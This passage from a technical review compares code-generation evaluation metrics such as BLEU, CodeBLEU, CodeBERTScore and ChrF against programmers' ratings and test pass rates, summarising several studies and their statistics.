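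According to its paper, CodeBERTScore keeps arithmetic operators and discards all other symbols. Taken literally, this includes `==`, `!=` and `<`. In the palindrome function where `!=` became `==`, the comparison would then omit the only wrong token, and the error could lower the score only by changing the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

Dristi and Dwyer tested how much CodeBERTScore depends on surface similarity, using 1,000 pairs of slow and fast Python programs that do the same thing. A metric that measured only function would give every pair the same score. CodeBERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with surface similarity, about the same as CodeBLEU's 0.87 and well above CrystalBLEU's 0.59. Its learned vectors allow softer matches between tokens, but pairs that look less alike still tend to score lower.

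### Best matches can reuse a token

Unlike BLEU, CodeBERTScore does not clip repeated matches. In the small matrix above, the reference's `x` is the best match for both `x` and `0`.

CodeBERTScore can miss repeated code. If the reference is `charge(card)` and the candidate calls `charge(card)` twice, the candidate bills the customer twice. But every token in each has a close match in the other, so precision and recall are both close to 1. The same candidate has a BLEU score of 0.35.

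A one-to-one assignment would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues compared their best-match rule with an "optimal matching" method, which spreads each token's weight over the other text so that no token can be matched with everything. When both methods used single words, the best-match rule correlated better with human judgement on translations into English from all seven languages tested. But translation systems seldom repeat a whole sentence, so this result doesn't settle the question for code, where repeating a statement usually changes what the program does.

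### Length limits

CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the general BERTScore implementation in Lightning AI's *BERT Score* documentation has the same default maximum. The tokeniser splits long names into several tokens, and the instruction takes up part of the space. A 100-token instruction leaves about 410 tokens for code. If the software cuts a 600-token function to fit, roughly the last third has no effect on the score, so the metric misses any error there, including in the return statement that often ends a function.

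Evaluators can score long programs in chunks, but then a token can match only within its own chunk, so moving a helper function from the top of a file to the bottom would lower the score. Papers that score whole classes or files could at least report how many programs exceeded the limit.

### Newer encoders

CodeBERT dates from 2020, so its training data contains no later libraries or language features. It has to infer what a new function does from the pieces of its name and the surrounding code. Zhou and colleagues present the metric's dependence on an underlying model as mostly an advantage, since anyone can substitute a stronger one. Few people seem to have done so. *OpenClassGen* still used CodeBERT in 2025, and Ecosyste.ms counted about 1,000 downloads of the CodeBERTScore package a month but no change to its code in the preceding year.

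The closest thing to a test of newer encoders uses code comments instead of programs. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people label errors in 12,500 comments that five models had written in English, Dutch, Chinese, Greek and Polish. They then tested BERTScore and a related metric with more recent models, including multilingual and code-specific ones. None reliably separated correct comments from incorrect ones, and some scores barely distinguished correct comments from random noise. Adding more surrounding context did not consistently help, which is a reason to be cautious about the gain from 0.50 to 0.52. Although comments are not programs, the matching rule is the same, and the result suggests that the encoder's age is not the main problem.

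*CODE-DITING* (2025) describes CodeScore-R, a metric with a different training goal. It uses UniXcoder, a later encoder than CodeBERT, and *contrastive learning*, which trains a model to give matching items similar vectors and mismatched items dissimilar ones. CodeScore-R also uses mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program that alter its behaviour. This addresses the weakness, since the model has to learn that a single operator can matter.

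*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) uses contrastive learning to compare the candidate with the task description, without a reference solution. If f is the cosine between their two vectors, the training penalty is 1 − f for code that passes its tests and max(0, f − m) for code that fails, so failing code incurs no penalty when f is at or below the margin m. One version leaves the encoders from the CodeBERTScore paper unchanged and trains only a linear layer on top. On Python problems from HumanEval, this version had a τ of 0.67 with test results, compared with 0.46 for CodeBERTScore.

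The encoder is the same 2023 model in both cases, so its vectors apparently contain information about correctness that cosines and best matches don't use. The amount is uncertain because the linear layer was trained on test results from the same benchmark. If the random splits put answers to one problem in both the training and the test data, part of the gain comes from training on the same problems. Ghoummaid and colleagues say the metric's performance on entirely new kinds of task is uncertain. They also found that the language-specific encoders did better on test results and plain CodeBERT did better on human ratings, but they froze the language-specific encoders and trained CodeBERT, so the difference could come from the choice of encoder, the training or both.

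## How well the scores agree with programmers' ratings

The papers that introduced RUBY and CodeBLEU tested these metrics against human ratings, but compared them with few metrics other than BLEU. Evtikhiev and colleagues ran an independent test of six metrics: BLEU, CodeBLEU, RUBY and three older scores that ignore code structure.

- ROUGE-L, from text summarisation, finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the F1 of that series' share of the candidate and its share of the reference.
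- METEOR, the translation metric that also accepts stems and synonyms, matches single words and lowers the score when the matches are scattered.
- ChrF compares runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and counts recall twice as much as precision.

ROUGE-L and ChrF can still score wrong code above correct code. On the running example, the wrong `return sum(x) * len(x)` gets 0.90 from ROUGE-L and 0.77 from ChrF, while the correct `return statistics.mean(x)` gets 0.47 and 0.35. Unsmoothed BLEU, however, gives the correct answer a zero.

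### The snippets and the graders

The main dataset, CoNaLa, pairs questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with Python answers, nearly all one line long. Its test set has 472 different questions. Evtikhiev and colleagues collected answers from five models: the dataset's own baseline, three versions of a 2018 model called tranX, and OpenAI's Codex. The other dataset has 66 test cards from the video game Hearthstone, and the task is to write a Python class for each card. Only two models were available for it, NL2Code and GCNN. The team left Codex out because it reproduced the reference classes, which it had evidently seen in training.

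Graders saw the snippets in random order, without knowing which model or person had written them, and marked each from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the problem |
| 1 | contains something relevant, but writing the solution from scratch is easier |
| 2 | useful, but needs significant changes |
| 3 | needs a slight change |
| 4 | solves the problem |

The paper probably had 16 graders for CoNaLa. Its methods section gives that number and the breakdown by experience adds up to it, but the introduction gives 12. All of the graders did research in software engineering, and three had less than two years of Python. Each generated snippet got about 4.5 grades on average, which an algorithm combined into one. Four people graded all the Hearthstone snippets.

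Zhou and colleagues, who reused the CoNaLa ratings to test CodeBERTScore, report 2,860 graded snippets and describe them as five answers to each of 472 questions, but that makes 2,360. According to the original paper, the other 500 are the dataset's reference solutions, which the graders marked along with the models' answers.

### How large a difference between models has to be

Evtikhiev and colleagues compared whole models, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They did not measure agreement on single snippets because Mathur and colleagues had argued that a stable score for one item takes at least 15 ratings, and each snippet had only 4.5 on average.

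| | Baseline | tranX | tranX, pretrained | tranX, pretrained and reranked | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| ChrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.5 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| METEOR | 28.4 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 |

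The graders rated Codex 20 points above the best tranX, but BLEU does not separate the two. CodeBLEU and RUBY separate Codex from the other four models but barely separate those four from each other. The reranked tranX has more than four times the baseline's rating but scores only three points higher on CodeBLEU. ChrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR agree with the graders on all five models.

Five models make only ten pairs, too few to find out how large a gap has to be. The team therefore built about 80 synthetic models, each by taking a real model and replacing 1% to 30% of its answers with other models' answers to the same questions that the graders had rated higher or lower. For each of the resulting 3,321 pairs, the team drew 1,000 random samples of the test questions and accepted a difference as real only if it held with at least 95% confidence. They did this for both the metric's scores and the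 grades, and counted how often the two results differed.

| Disagreement with graders on CoNaLa (%) | Gap under 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 10 | Over 10 | No significant gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 5.2 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 64.7 | 8.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 6.7 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 0 | 72.0 | 10.7 |
| METEOR | 4.7 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 0 | 81.5 | 14.2 |
| CodeBLEU | 6.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 80.9 | 16.5 |
| BLEU | 2.7 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 85.5 | 18.0 |
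| RUBY | 6.6 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 0 | 85.9 | 19.2 |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that a gap of less than five points on CoNaLa is not enough to claim that one model is better. Some metrics need a larger gap. When the gap is between five and ten points, only ChrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY are wrong less than 5% of the time. BLEU is wrong 12% of the time, so it needs a gap of about ten points.

The low percentages for gaps under two points are misleading, because that column covers only pairs whose gap was statistically significant. Most pairs with small BLEU gaps are in the "no significant gap" column, where the graders found a difference in 65% to 86% of cases, depending on the metric. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

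The method probably inflates these figures, though. The team chose the swapped answers by their grades, which guaranteed that the synthetic models would differ in grades, and built all of them from the same five models. A real improvement might change many answers slightly instead of replacing a few bad ones with good ones. I would treat five and ten points as rough guides for this dataset, not as general rules.

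On Hearthstone the paper recommends a threshold of two points, but this doesn't hold for every metric either. The graders' ratings did not separate the two real models (68.2 for NL2Code and 65.5 for GCNN), but NL2Code's BLEU score was significantly higher, at 74.5 to 69.2. Among synthetic pairs with a gap of four points or more, BLEU still failed to match the graders' judgement in 27% of cases, and METEOR in 23%.

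CodeBLEU scores, by contrast, did not differ significantly in 356 of the 435 Hearthstone pairs, and they disagreed with the graders on 62.5% of all pairs, the worst result in the study. Nearly every card class has the same outline, so the syntax trees probably match whether or not the card's effect is right. ROUGE-L had the least disagreement, at 21%, followed by ChrF at 28%. Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend ChrF as the standard metric in place of BLEU and CodeBLEU. They also ask researchers to publish their models' outputs, because nobody can test a small difference for significance without them.

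### Single snippets

Zhou and colleagues used the CoNaLa ratings for single snippets, comparing only answers to the same question. CodeBERTScore had the highest Kendall's τ at 0.517, followed by chrF at 0.470, CrystalBLEU at 0.411, BLEU at 0.374 and CodeBLEU at 0.350.

A metric with correlation τ puts (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order as the graders. That share is 76% for CodeBERTScore, 74% for chrF, 69% for BLEU and 68% for CodeBLEU, while guessing would give 50%. The standard deviations of τ over three runs were between 0.023 and 0.037, so the order of the lower metrics is uncertain.

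Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CodeBERTScore, later recomputed the correlations on the same ratings in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*. Ghoummaid and colleagues did the same in the paper that introduced MATCH.

| Kendall's τ with the CoNaLa ratings | Zhou and colleagues (2023) | Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) | Ghoummaid and colleagues (2025) |
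|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.421 | 0.577 |
| chrF (chrF++ in the middle column) | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.507 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.420 | 0.441 | 0.488 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.411 | 0.266 | not tested |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.293 | 0.148 |
| METEOR | 0.366 | 0.380 | 0.168 |
| RUBY | not tested | 0.366 | not tested |
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 0.226 | 0.256 |

BLEU's correlation on the same dataset ranges from 0.15 to 0.37 across the papers. They use different test splits and probably different tokenisers, metric versions and ways of pairing snippets, so τ values from different columns can't be compared.

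ChrF and ROUGE-L beat BLEU and CodeBLEU in every column. CodeBERTScore ranks first in two columns, but in the middle one it is behind chrF++, which adds single words and word pairs to chrF's character runs. It is also slightly behind plain BERTScore there, at 0.437, so training on code did not help in that column. CrystalBLEU is slightly ahead of BLEU in the first column but slightly behind it in the middle one.

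ChrF's strong showing is less surprising on one-line programs. A line with six or seven tokens has only three or four 4-grams, and one wrong token in the middle stops all of them from matching. ChrF compares runs of characters, so it has many more to match, and it gives partial credit when a candidate uses `sorted` where the reference has `sort`. It also needs no tokeniser or GPU. New code metrics should have to outperform it.

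### Why CodeBLEU did better in its own validation

Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 for CodeBLEU over system averages, while Zhou and colleagues found 0.54 for CodeBLEU and 0.60 for BLEU over single snippets from five models. Most of CodeBLEU's drop comes from the switch to single snippets. The averages for the same five models, in the CoNaLa table above, have a Pearson's r with the grades of 0.89 for CodeBLEU and 0.85 for BLEU. The two teams may have used different versions of CodeBLEU. Averaging hides most of the error, and CodeBLEU leads BLEU only in the averages.

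The number of data points also matters. The CoNaLa ratings cover 2,360 generated snippets, while the CodeBLEU paper covers only three or four systems per task. That paper also left out chrF and ROUGE-L, so it could not show whether they do better.

One-line programs are also hard to score with CodeBLEU because they contain little structure. In an example from Evtikhiev and colleagues, the task is to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`. The correct answer is `''.join(['a', 'b', 'c'])`. The baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless but has a BLEU of 48. CodeBLEU's new terms do little to correct this. Microsoft's released code gives every candidate zero for data flow because the reference has no variables, and the useless answer still gets subtree credit for its list of three strings.

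But short code can't be the whole explanation, because CodeBLEU does no better on long code. On the Hearthstone classes, Zhou, Kim and colleagues found a τ of 0.418 for CodeBLEU, the lowest of the ten similarity metrics they tested, compared with 0.469 for BLEU and 0.617 for RUBY. METEOR had the highest, at 0.688, although it did poorly when Evtikhiev and colleagues compared whole models on the same dataset. These results are compatible, because a metric can rank single answers well and still exaggerate a small difference between two models.

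### What the ratings measure

The CoNaLa scale measures how useful a snippet is to a programmer, and only its top grade requires the snippet to work. Evtikhiev and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates for the task of removing `None` values from a dictionary `d`. The first, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has one bracket too many and would also drop zeros and empty strings. The second is `list(d.values())`. Both fail any test, but the first is much easier to repair. This scale, like the grades used to validate RUBY, suits similarity scores because they also give partial credit for near misses.

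Programmers also found the references imperfect. According to *ICE-Score* (2023), which introduced a metric that asks a language model to grade code, human graders gave CoNaLa's reference solutions an average of 3.4 out of 4. An exact copy of a reference would get full marks from most similarity metrics but about 85% from the graders. Adding the reference to the language model's prompt did not significantly improve the model's agreement with the ratings.

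Programmers often disagree with each other as well. Zhou, Kim and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average over pairs of graders was 0.26 on CoNaLa and 0.31 on Hearthstone. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because basic kappa treats a 3 against a 4 the same as a 0 against a 4. The average was 0.60 on a dataset of bug fixes that developers rated from 0 to 1. Still, no metric can match the CoNaLa grades closely when the graders differ this much, and with 4.5 grades per snippet, much of that noise remains in the combined grade.

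### Ratings of newer models' code

The models behind the CoNaLa ratings date from 2021 or earlier. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, collected new ratings for 12 code models released between August 2023 and September 2024. Two people scored 150 answers per task from 1 to 5, using written criteria for each score. They agreed much more closely than the CoNaLa raters, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for code generation and 0.83 for translation between programming languages. The study did not test CodeBLEU.

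| Pearson's r with ratings | Code generation | Code translation |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| ChrF++ | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore with a code model | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o as judge, no reference | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The simple baselines again agree best with programmers' ratings, and the learned vectors do worse than BLEU on code generation. Wang and colleagues think overlap works fairly well for generation because the tasks mostly involve calling a project's own functions with the right arguments, so a good answer has to contain many of the reference's words.

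The low correlations on translation are striking because RUBY and CodeBLEU had their original successes there. The references probably explain the difference. The Java-to-C# studies used ports of the original programs as references, while Wang and colleagues took their programs from Rosetta Code, a site where people post solutions to the same task in many languages. The models often copied statements from the original program with small changes, whereas the reference solved the same task differently. A faithful translation could therefore look quite unlike its reference. GPT-4o, which judged without a reference, did far better.

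Ratings of more recent output rarely come with similarity scores. *OODEval* (2026) includes human ratings of object-oriented designs, which are plans of the classes and their relationships made before the code is written. A metric built to score these designs, which compares class names, attributes, methods and relationships, had a Pearson correlation above 0.5 with the ratings. BLEU and CodeBERTScore correlated with them much less closely.

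Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had developers review whole projects by GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model got 14 prompts and no starter code, and had to write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Szych and Schwerk compared the reviews with tests and a code-quality tool. The developers found problems that the correctness tests had missed, especially in whether the code was ready for production. A similarity score would have been hard to apply, because each model chose its own files, classes and functions, and a reference project would have been only one of many reasonable designs.

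## How well the scores predict whether code passes its tests

The programmers in the previous section gave partial credit to code that needed a small repair, but such code fails its tests. Zhou and colleagues also checked how well CodeBERTScore and eight other metrics predict whether code passes its tests.

### The HumanEval comparison

Zhou and colleagues used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Other researchers had translated it into 18 programming languages and published the answers of OpenAI's 2022 Codex model (code-davinci-002), each marked as passing or failing. Zhou and colleagues chose Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. The translations had no reference solutions, so the team took them from HumanEval-X, another multilingual version.

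Here, Kendall's τ compares only answers to the same problem. This matters because a problem with a short, conventional solution tends to produce high similarity scores for all its answers, right or wrong. The formula also leaves out ties, so a pair of answers counts only if one passes and the other fails. The table gives the average τ over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
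|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 (0.030) | 0.112 (0.059) | 0.393 (0.083) | 0.248 (0.075) |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 (0.034) | 0.175 (0.021) | 0.366 (0.079) | 0.261 (0.065) |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 (0.024) | 0.046 (0.009) | 0.391 (0.080) | 0.118 (0.057) |
| METEOR | 0.558 (0.058) | 0.301 (0.061) | 0.418 (0.090) | 0.324 (0.075) |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 (0.068) | 0.327 (0.086) | 0.422 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.054) |

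In the CodeBERTScore paper's table, CodeBERTScore has an average τ of 0.405 over the four languages and METEOR has 0.400, with METEOR slightly ahead in Java and JavaScript. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that CodeBERTScore correlates better with correctness than all existing metrics. The standard deviations are also often much larger than the gaps between metrics. In Python, for example, CodeBERTScore leads BLEU by 0.029, and both standard deviations are above 0.08. Some of that spread probably affects all metrics alike, since each run covers different problems, but the paper has no paired test that would separate this shared variation from differences between the metrics.

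The metrics differ most clearly in C++, where CrystalBLEU's τ falls to 0.046, barely better than guessing, and CodeBERTScore is well ahead of all three BLEU variants. Even so, the programming language matters more than the metric. BLEU has a higher τ in Java than CodeBERTScore has in any of the other three languages.

Ghoummaid and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same Codex outputs with five random splits of the data. CodeBERTScore again did best among the similarity metrics, but METEOR was no longer close, with a τ in C++ of 0.204 instead of the earlier 0.301. chrF came second, between 0.012 and 0.025 behind CodeBERTScore in every language. The two teams may have used different versions of METEOR.

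### Choosing between two outputs

A τ of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 means that the metric scores the passing answer above the failing one in 65%, 70% or 75% of the pairs counted, respectively.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and someone generates two answers and keeps the one with the higher score. Both answers pass in 25% of cases, and exactly one passes in 50%. With a τ of 0.4, the passing answer has the higher score in 70% of the cases where only one passes, so the kept answer works 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 60% of the time. Keeping one at random works 50% of the time and a perfect metric would reach 75%, so the score provides 10 of the 25 percentage points that could be gained.

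Nobody would choose answers this way in practice, because the score requires a reference solution, which they could use instead. The realistic use is to compare models by their average scores, but averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same model, for example because its style resembles the references.

### Ten models and a weaker correlation

Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested whether scores such as CodeBERTScore track correctness. The study used about 4,200 answers from ten models to HumanEval and to 257 problems from MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with about three tests each. Eight of the models were open, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

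His measure is the *point-biserial correlation*, which is Pearson's r when one of the two variables is only ever 0 or 1.

| Score | Correlation with passing the tests |
|---|---|
| Edit similarity (characters) | 0.186 |
| CodeBERTScore (F1) | 0.162 |
| BERTScore | 0.103 |

With this many answers, all three correlations are statistically significant, but they are weak. CodeBERTScore's correlation of 0.162 means it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether answers pass. Character-level edit distance, which needs no trained model, did slightly better.

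These numbers aren't on the same scale as Kendall's τ. If the scores of passing and failing answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.162 would mean that a random passing answer outscores a random failing one about 59% of the time, equivalent to a τ of about 0.18. That is less than half of the 0.422 that Zhou and colleagues found for Python. Part of the difference arises because Naik pools answers across problems, so the scores also vary with how conventional each problem's solution is.

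More troubling, a model that passes few problems can have a higher average CodeBERTScore than one that passes many. On MBPP, WizardCoder-13B passed 1.2% of the problems and averaged 0.752, while CodeGemma-7B passed 49.4% and averaged 0.749. On HumanEval, WizardCoder passed 2.4% and averaged 0.737, while StarChat2-15B passed 36.6% and averaged 0.500.

WizardCoder and CodeLLaMA-13B, which did about as badly, are code models and these are easy problems, so their answers may well have contained good code in a form that the test script couldn't run. If so, the true correlation is somewhat higher than 0.162. Naik does not report the correlation without those two models.

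He attributes the weak result to the vectors, which seem to capture the syntax of code but not whether two programs are equivalent. This agrees with earlier studies of code models. In his own check, replacing the candidates' variable names with generic ones such as `var2` lowered the average CodeBERTScore by only 0.032 and left the ranking of answers almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

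The study also helps explain CrystalBLEU's poor results. Even with only the 50 most common n-grams removed, 48% of the comparisons between two models' answers ended in a tie, compared with 17% for BLEU and 3% for CodeBERTScore. The median CrystalBLEU score was zero.

### CodeBLEU and questions from Stack Overflow

HumanEval problems mostly need no libraries. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, built a benchmark called ODEX from 945 Stack Overflow questions that involve 79 Python libraries. They wrote 1,707 tests for it and compared five metrics with pass rates for OpenAI's Codex models and Salesforce's CodeGen models. The English questions gave these results, with all scores out of 100:

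| Model | Pass rate | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cushman-001 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 43.1 | 3.2 |
| Codex davinci-001 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 3.3 |
| Codex davinci-002 | 47.2 | 38.8 | 44.4 | 3.8 |
| CodeGen 350M | 26.3 | 12.0 | 30.1 | 4.9 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 35.2 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 5.3 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.5 | 12.4 | 31.4 | 4.5 |

CodeBLEU ranks the weakest model, CodeGen 350M, above the strongest, davinci-002. Across the six models, its Pearson correlation with the pass rate is about −0.23. It orders the Codex models correctly, but its score rises by only half a point when the pass rate rises by 14 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that CodeBLEU may be unsuitable for short snippets, which fits its problems with code that has little structure or data flow. The other metrics aren't reliable here either. For example, BLEU scores CodeGen 2.7B far below cushman-001, although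 CodeGen 2.7B passes more tests.

The team also split davinci-002's answers into those that passed and those that failed. The two groups had almost the same BLEU scores, and the other four metrics showed a similar pattern.

### Why one reference is not enough

For some ODEX answers, BLEU is a poor guide to whether the code works. One task is to double every value in a dictionary. The reference does this with a single call to `update`, and the model wrote a two-line loop that works just as well but has a BLEU score of 4.8. In another task, the model called `re.match` where the reference calls `re.findall`. Its answer fails the test but has a BLEU score of 92.5. A third answer fails because it leaves out a space inside a string, but its BLEU score is 100 because BLEU's tokeniser ignores spaces.

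These cases arise because the score measures distance to one program. Replacing a single token in a 50-token reference can produce thousands of programs that match the other 49 tokens, and nearly all of them are wrong or won't compile. A programmer who solves the same task independently will usually differ from the reference in many more places. So the programs closest to the reference are mostly wrong, and any cutoff loose enough to accept independent correct solutions also accepts these wrong programs. Adding a second reference helps with correct solutions that resemble it, but wrong programs close to it then score well too.

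The scores correlate somewhat with passing tests, for two reasons. Short tasks often have one or two conventional solutions, so a correct answer has a fair chance of looking like the reference. Many wrong answers from weak models also look very different from the reference, because they are incomplete or do something else. The correlation therefore depends on how bad the wrong answers are.

*Functional Entropy* (2026) uses CodeBLEU without a reference solution, to measure how much several answers from one model to the same problem agree. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, this agreement separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 for five models from OpenAI and Google. (AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random incorrect one.) Having a language model judge whether the answers are equivalent did better, at up to 0.87. Because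 the AUROC compares answers to different problems, some of the success probably comes from separating easy problems, where answers agree, from hard ones. Still, the result suggests that CodeBLEU's weakness comes partly from relying on a single reference and not only from its formula.

### Current models fail differently

Better models make fewer crude mistakes, so similarity to a reference should become less informative as models improve. *CONCUR* (2026) has some evidence on this from testing 23 models on 115 Java problems that need several threads running at once. An answer counted as correct if it compiled and Java PathFinder, a tool that explores the orders in which threads can run, found no errors. The study used only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU.

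| Model | Pass rate (%) | CodeBLEU | Answers that didn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 0.576 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8 | 0.579 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 0.574 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 0.547 | 11 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7 | 0.458 | 29 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.1 | 0.403 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 | 0.503 | 103 |

*CONCUR* concludes that CodeBLEU is only weakly related to correctness. This slightly understates the relationship for whole models, since the Pearson correlation between pass rate and CodeBLEU across all 23 is about 0.72. But much of that comes from the four strongest models, and without them the correlation drops to about 0.45. CodeBLEU barely separates the top three models, whose scores are within 0.005 of each other although their pass rates differ by 11 points. Only three of the 102 wrong answers from these models failed to compile. The rest were plausible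 Java programs with faults such as two threads changing the same data at once. When single answers were compared, the correct ones had a slightly higher median score, but the ranges overlapped heavily.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, tested code that is almost correct. They had recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alter working programs by rules such as "introduce off-by-one errors" or "swap binary operators". Other rules made the code harder to read without breaking it. Tests confirmed whether each program still worked, and a programmer then checked its score. The scores ran from 5 for code ready to use to 1 for code needing major repairs, with 0 for programs that solved an unrelated task. The finished benchmark has 1,962 programs.

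| Kendall's τ with the scores | All programs | Without unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.358 | 0.093 |
| chrF++ | 0.375 | 0.107 |
| Edit similarity | 0.354 | 0.124 |
| ICE-Score with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 0.559 | 0.339 |

The similarity metrics succeeded mostly by recognising programs that solved a different task. Without those programs, CodeBLEU's τ fell from 0.358 to 0.093. The language-model judge's correlation also fell, but remained moderate. These figures are not directly comparable with those for HumanEval, because the target here combines correctness with readability. Still, the same effect probably applies to the earlier results. A τ of 0.4 on a 2022 model's answers may depend heavily on the metric recognising hopeless answers.

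*CodeScore* (2023) found that CodeBLEU's correlation with correctness falls as programs get longer, until CodeBLEU does about as badly as BLEU. Current models write much longer programs than the one-line answers and short functions in most of these studies.

The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal in code generation research. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) still reports CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L, but only as a supplement to the pass rate.

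### Do the scores measure repair effort instead?

A common defence of similarity metrics is that they show how close a failed attempt came to being correct. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, recommends them for this purpose. Naik also thinks CodeBERTScore could measure editing effort, and found a τ of 0.72 between it and edit similarity.

But edit similarity also compares the code with the reference, so the 0.72 only measures how well two similarity scores agree. It doesn't show that either score predicts how much work a repair takes. A failed answer that uses a different method from the reference may need only one small fix, and nobody would repair it by rewriting it to match the reference.

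Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the metrics reflect repair effort, using a scale that separates programs that need a local fix from those that need restructuring. No metric, including the language-model judges, could distinguish the two groups. The Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification, were all 0.10 or lower. So far, little supports the argument from repair effort except cases like `re.match`, in which the failed answer happens to follow the reference.

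### Trained scorers and language-model judges

Ghoummaid and colleagues tested whether other metrics that don't run the code predict correctness better than similarity scores do. They compared MATCH, their trained metric, with a language-model judge and the usual similarity scores. Besides HumanEval, they used MBPP-Eval, which has about 24 answers per task from various models and about 100 generated tests for each. On MBPP-Eval, the metrics have to predict the share of tests that an answer passes.

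| Kendall's τ | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript | MBPP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.492 | 0.202 | 0.388 | 0.238 | 0.150 |
| chrF | 0.527 | 0.319 | 0.439 | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.481 | 0.244 | 0.390 | 0.238 | 0.268 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.464 | 0.331 | 0.240 |
| ICE-Score with GPT-4o as judge | 0.616 | 0.509 | 0.341 | 0.540 | 0.275 |
| CodeScore, no reference | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.341 |
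| MATCH, frozen encoders | 0.673 | 0.494 | 0.668 | 0.439 | 0.374 |

On MBPP-Eval, CodeBERTScore drops to 0.240, below ROUGE-1, which counts only shared single tokens. MATCH and CodeScore do better, but both were trained on test results from the same benchmark.

One Java example shows that both kinds of metric can give a wrong answer a high score. The task is to add up the decimal digits of a number and return the sum in binary. One answer added up the binary digits instead, yet CodeBERTScore gave it 0.896 and the judge gave it full marks.

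Newer judges are better at spotting such errors but tend to reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models working without tests rejected many correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse. When asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs on HumanEval or MBPP but rejected more of the correct ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models on pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a hardware design language. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

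A judge with a low false-alarm rate would be far more useful than any similarity score, and at least one model seems to have achieved this, with a rate of 2%.

### Are the tests good enough?

Tests are incomplete, so a low correlation between similarity scores and test results may partly reflect wrong pass/fail labels. *CONCUR* reports a manual inspection of 115 programs that had passed its automatic checks, nine of which were wrong. In one, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share, so they could not interfere with each other.

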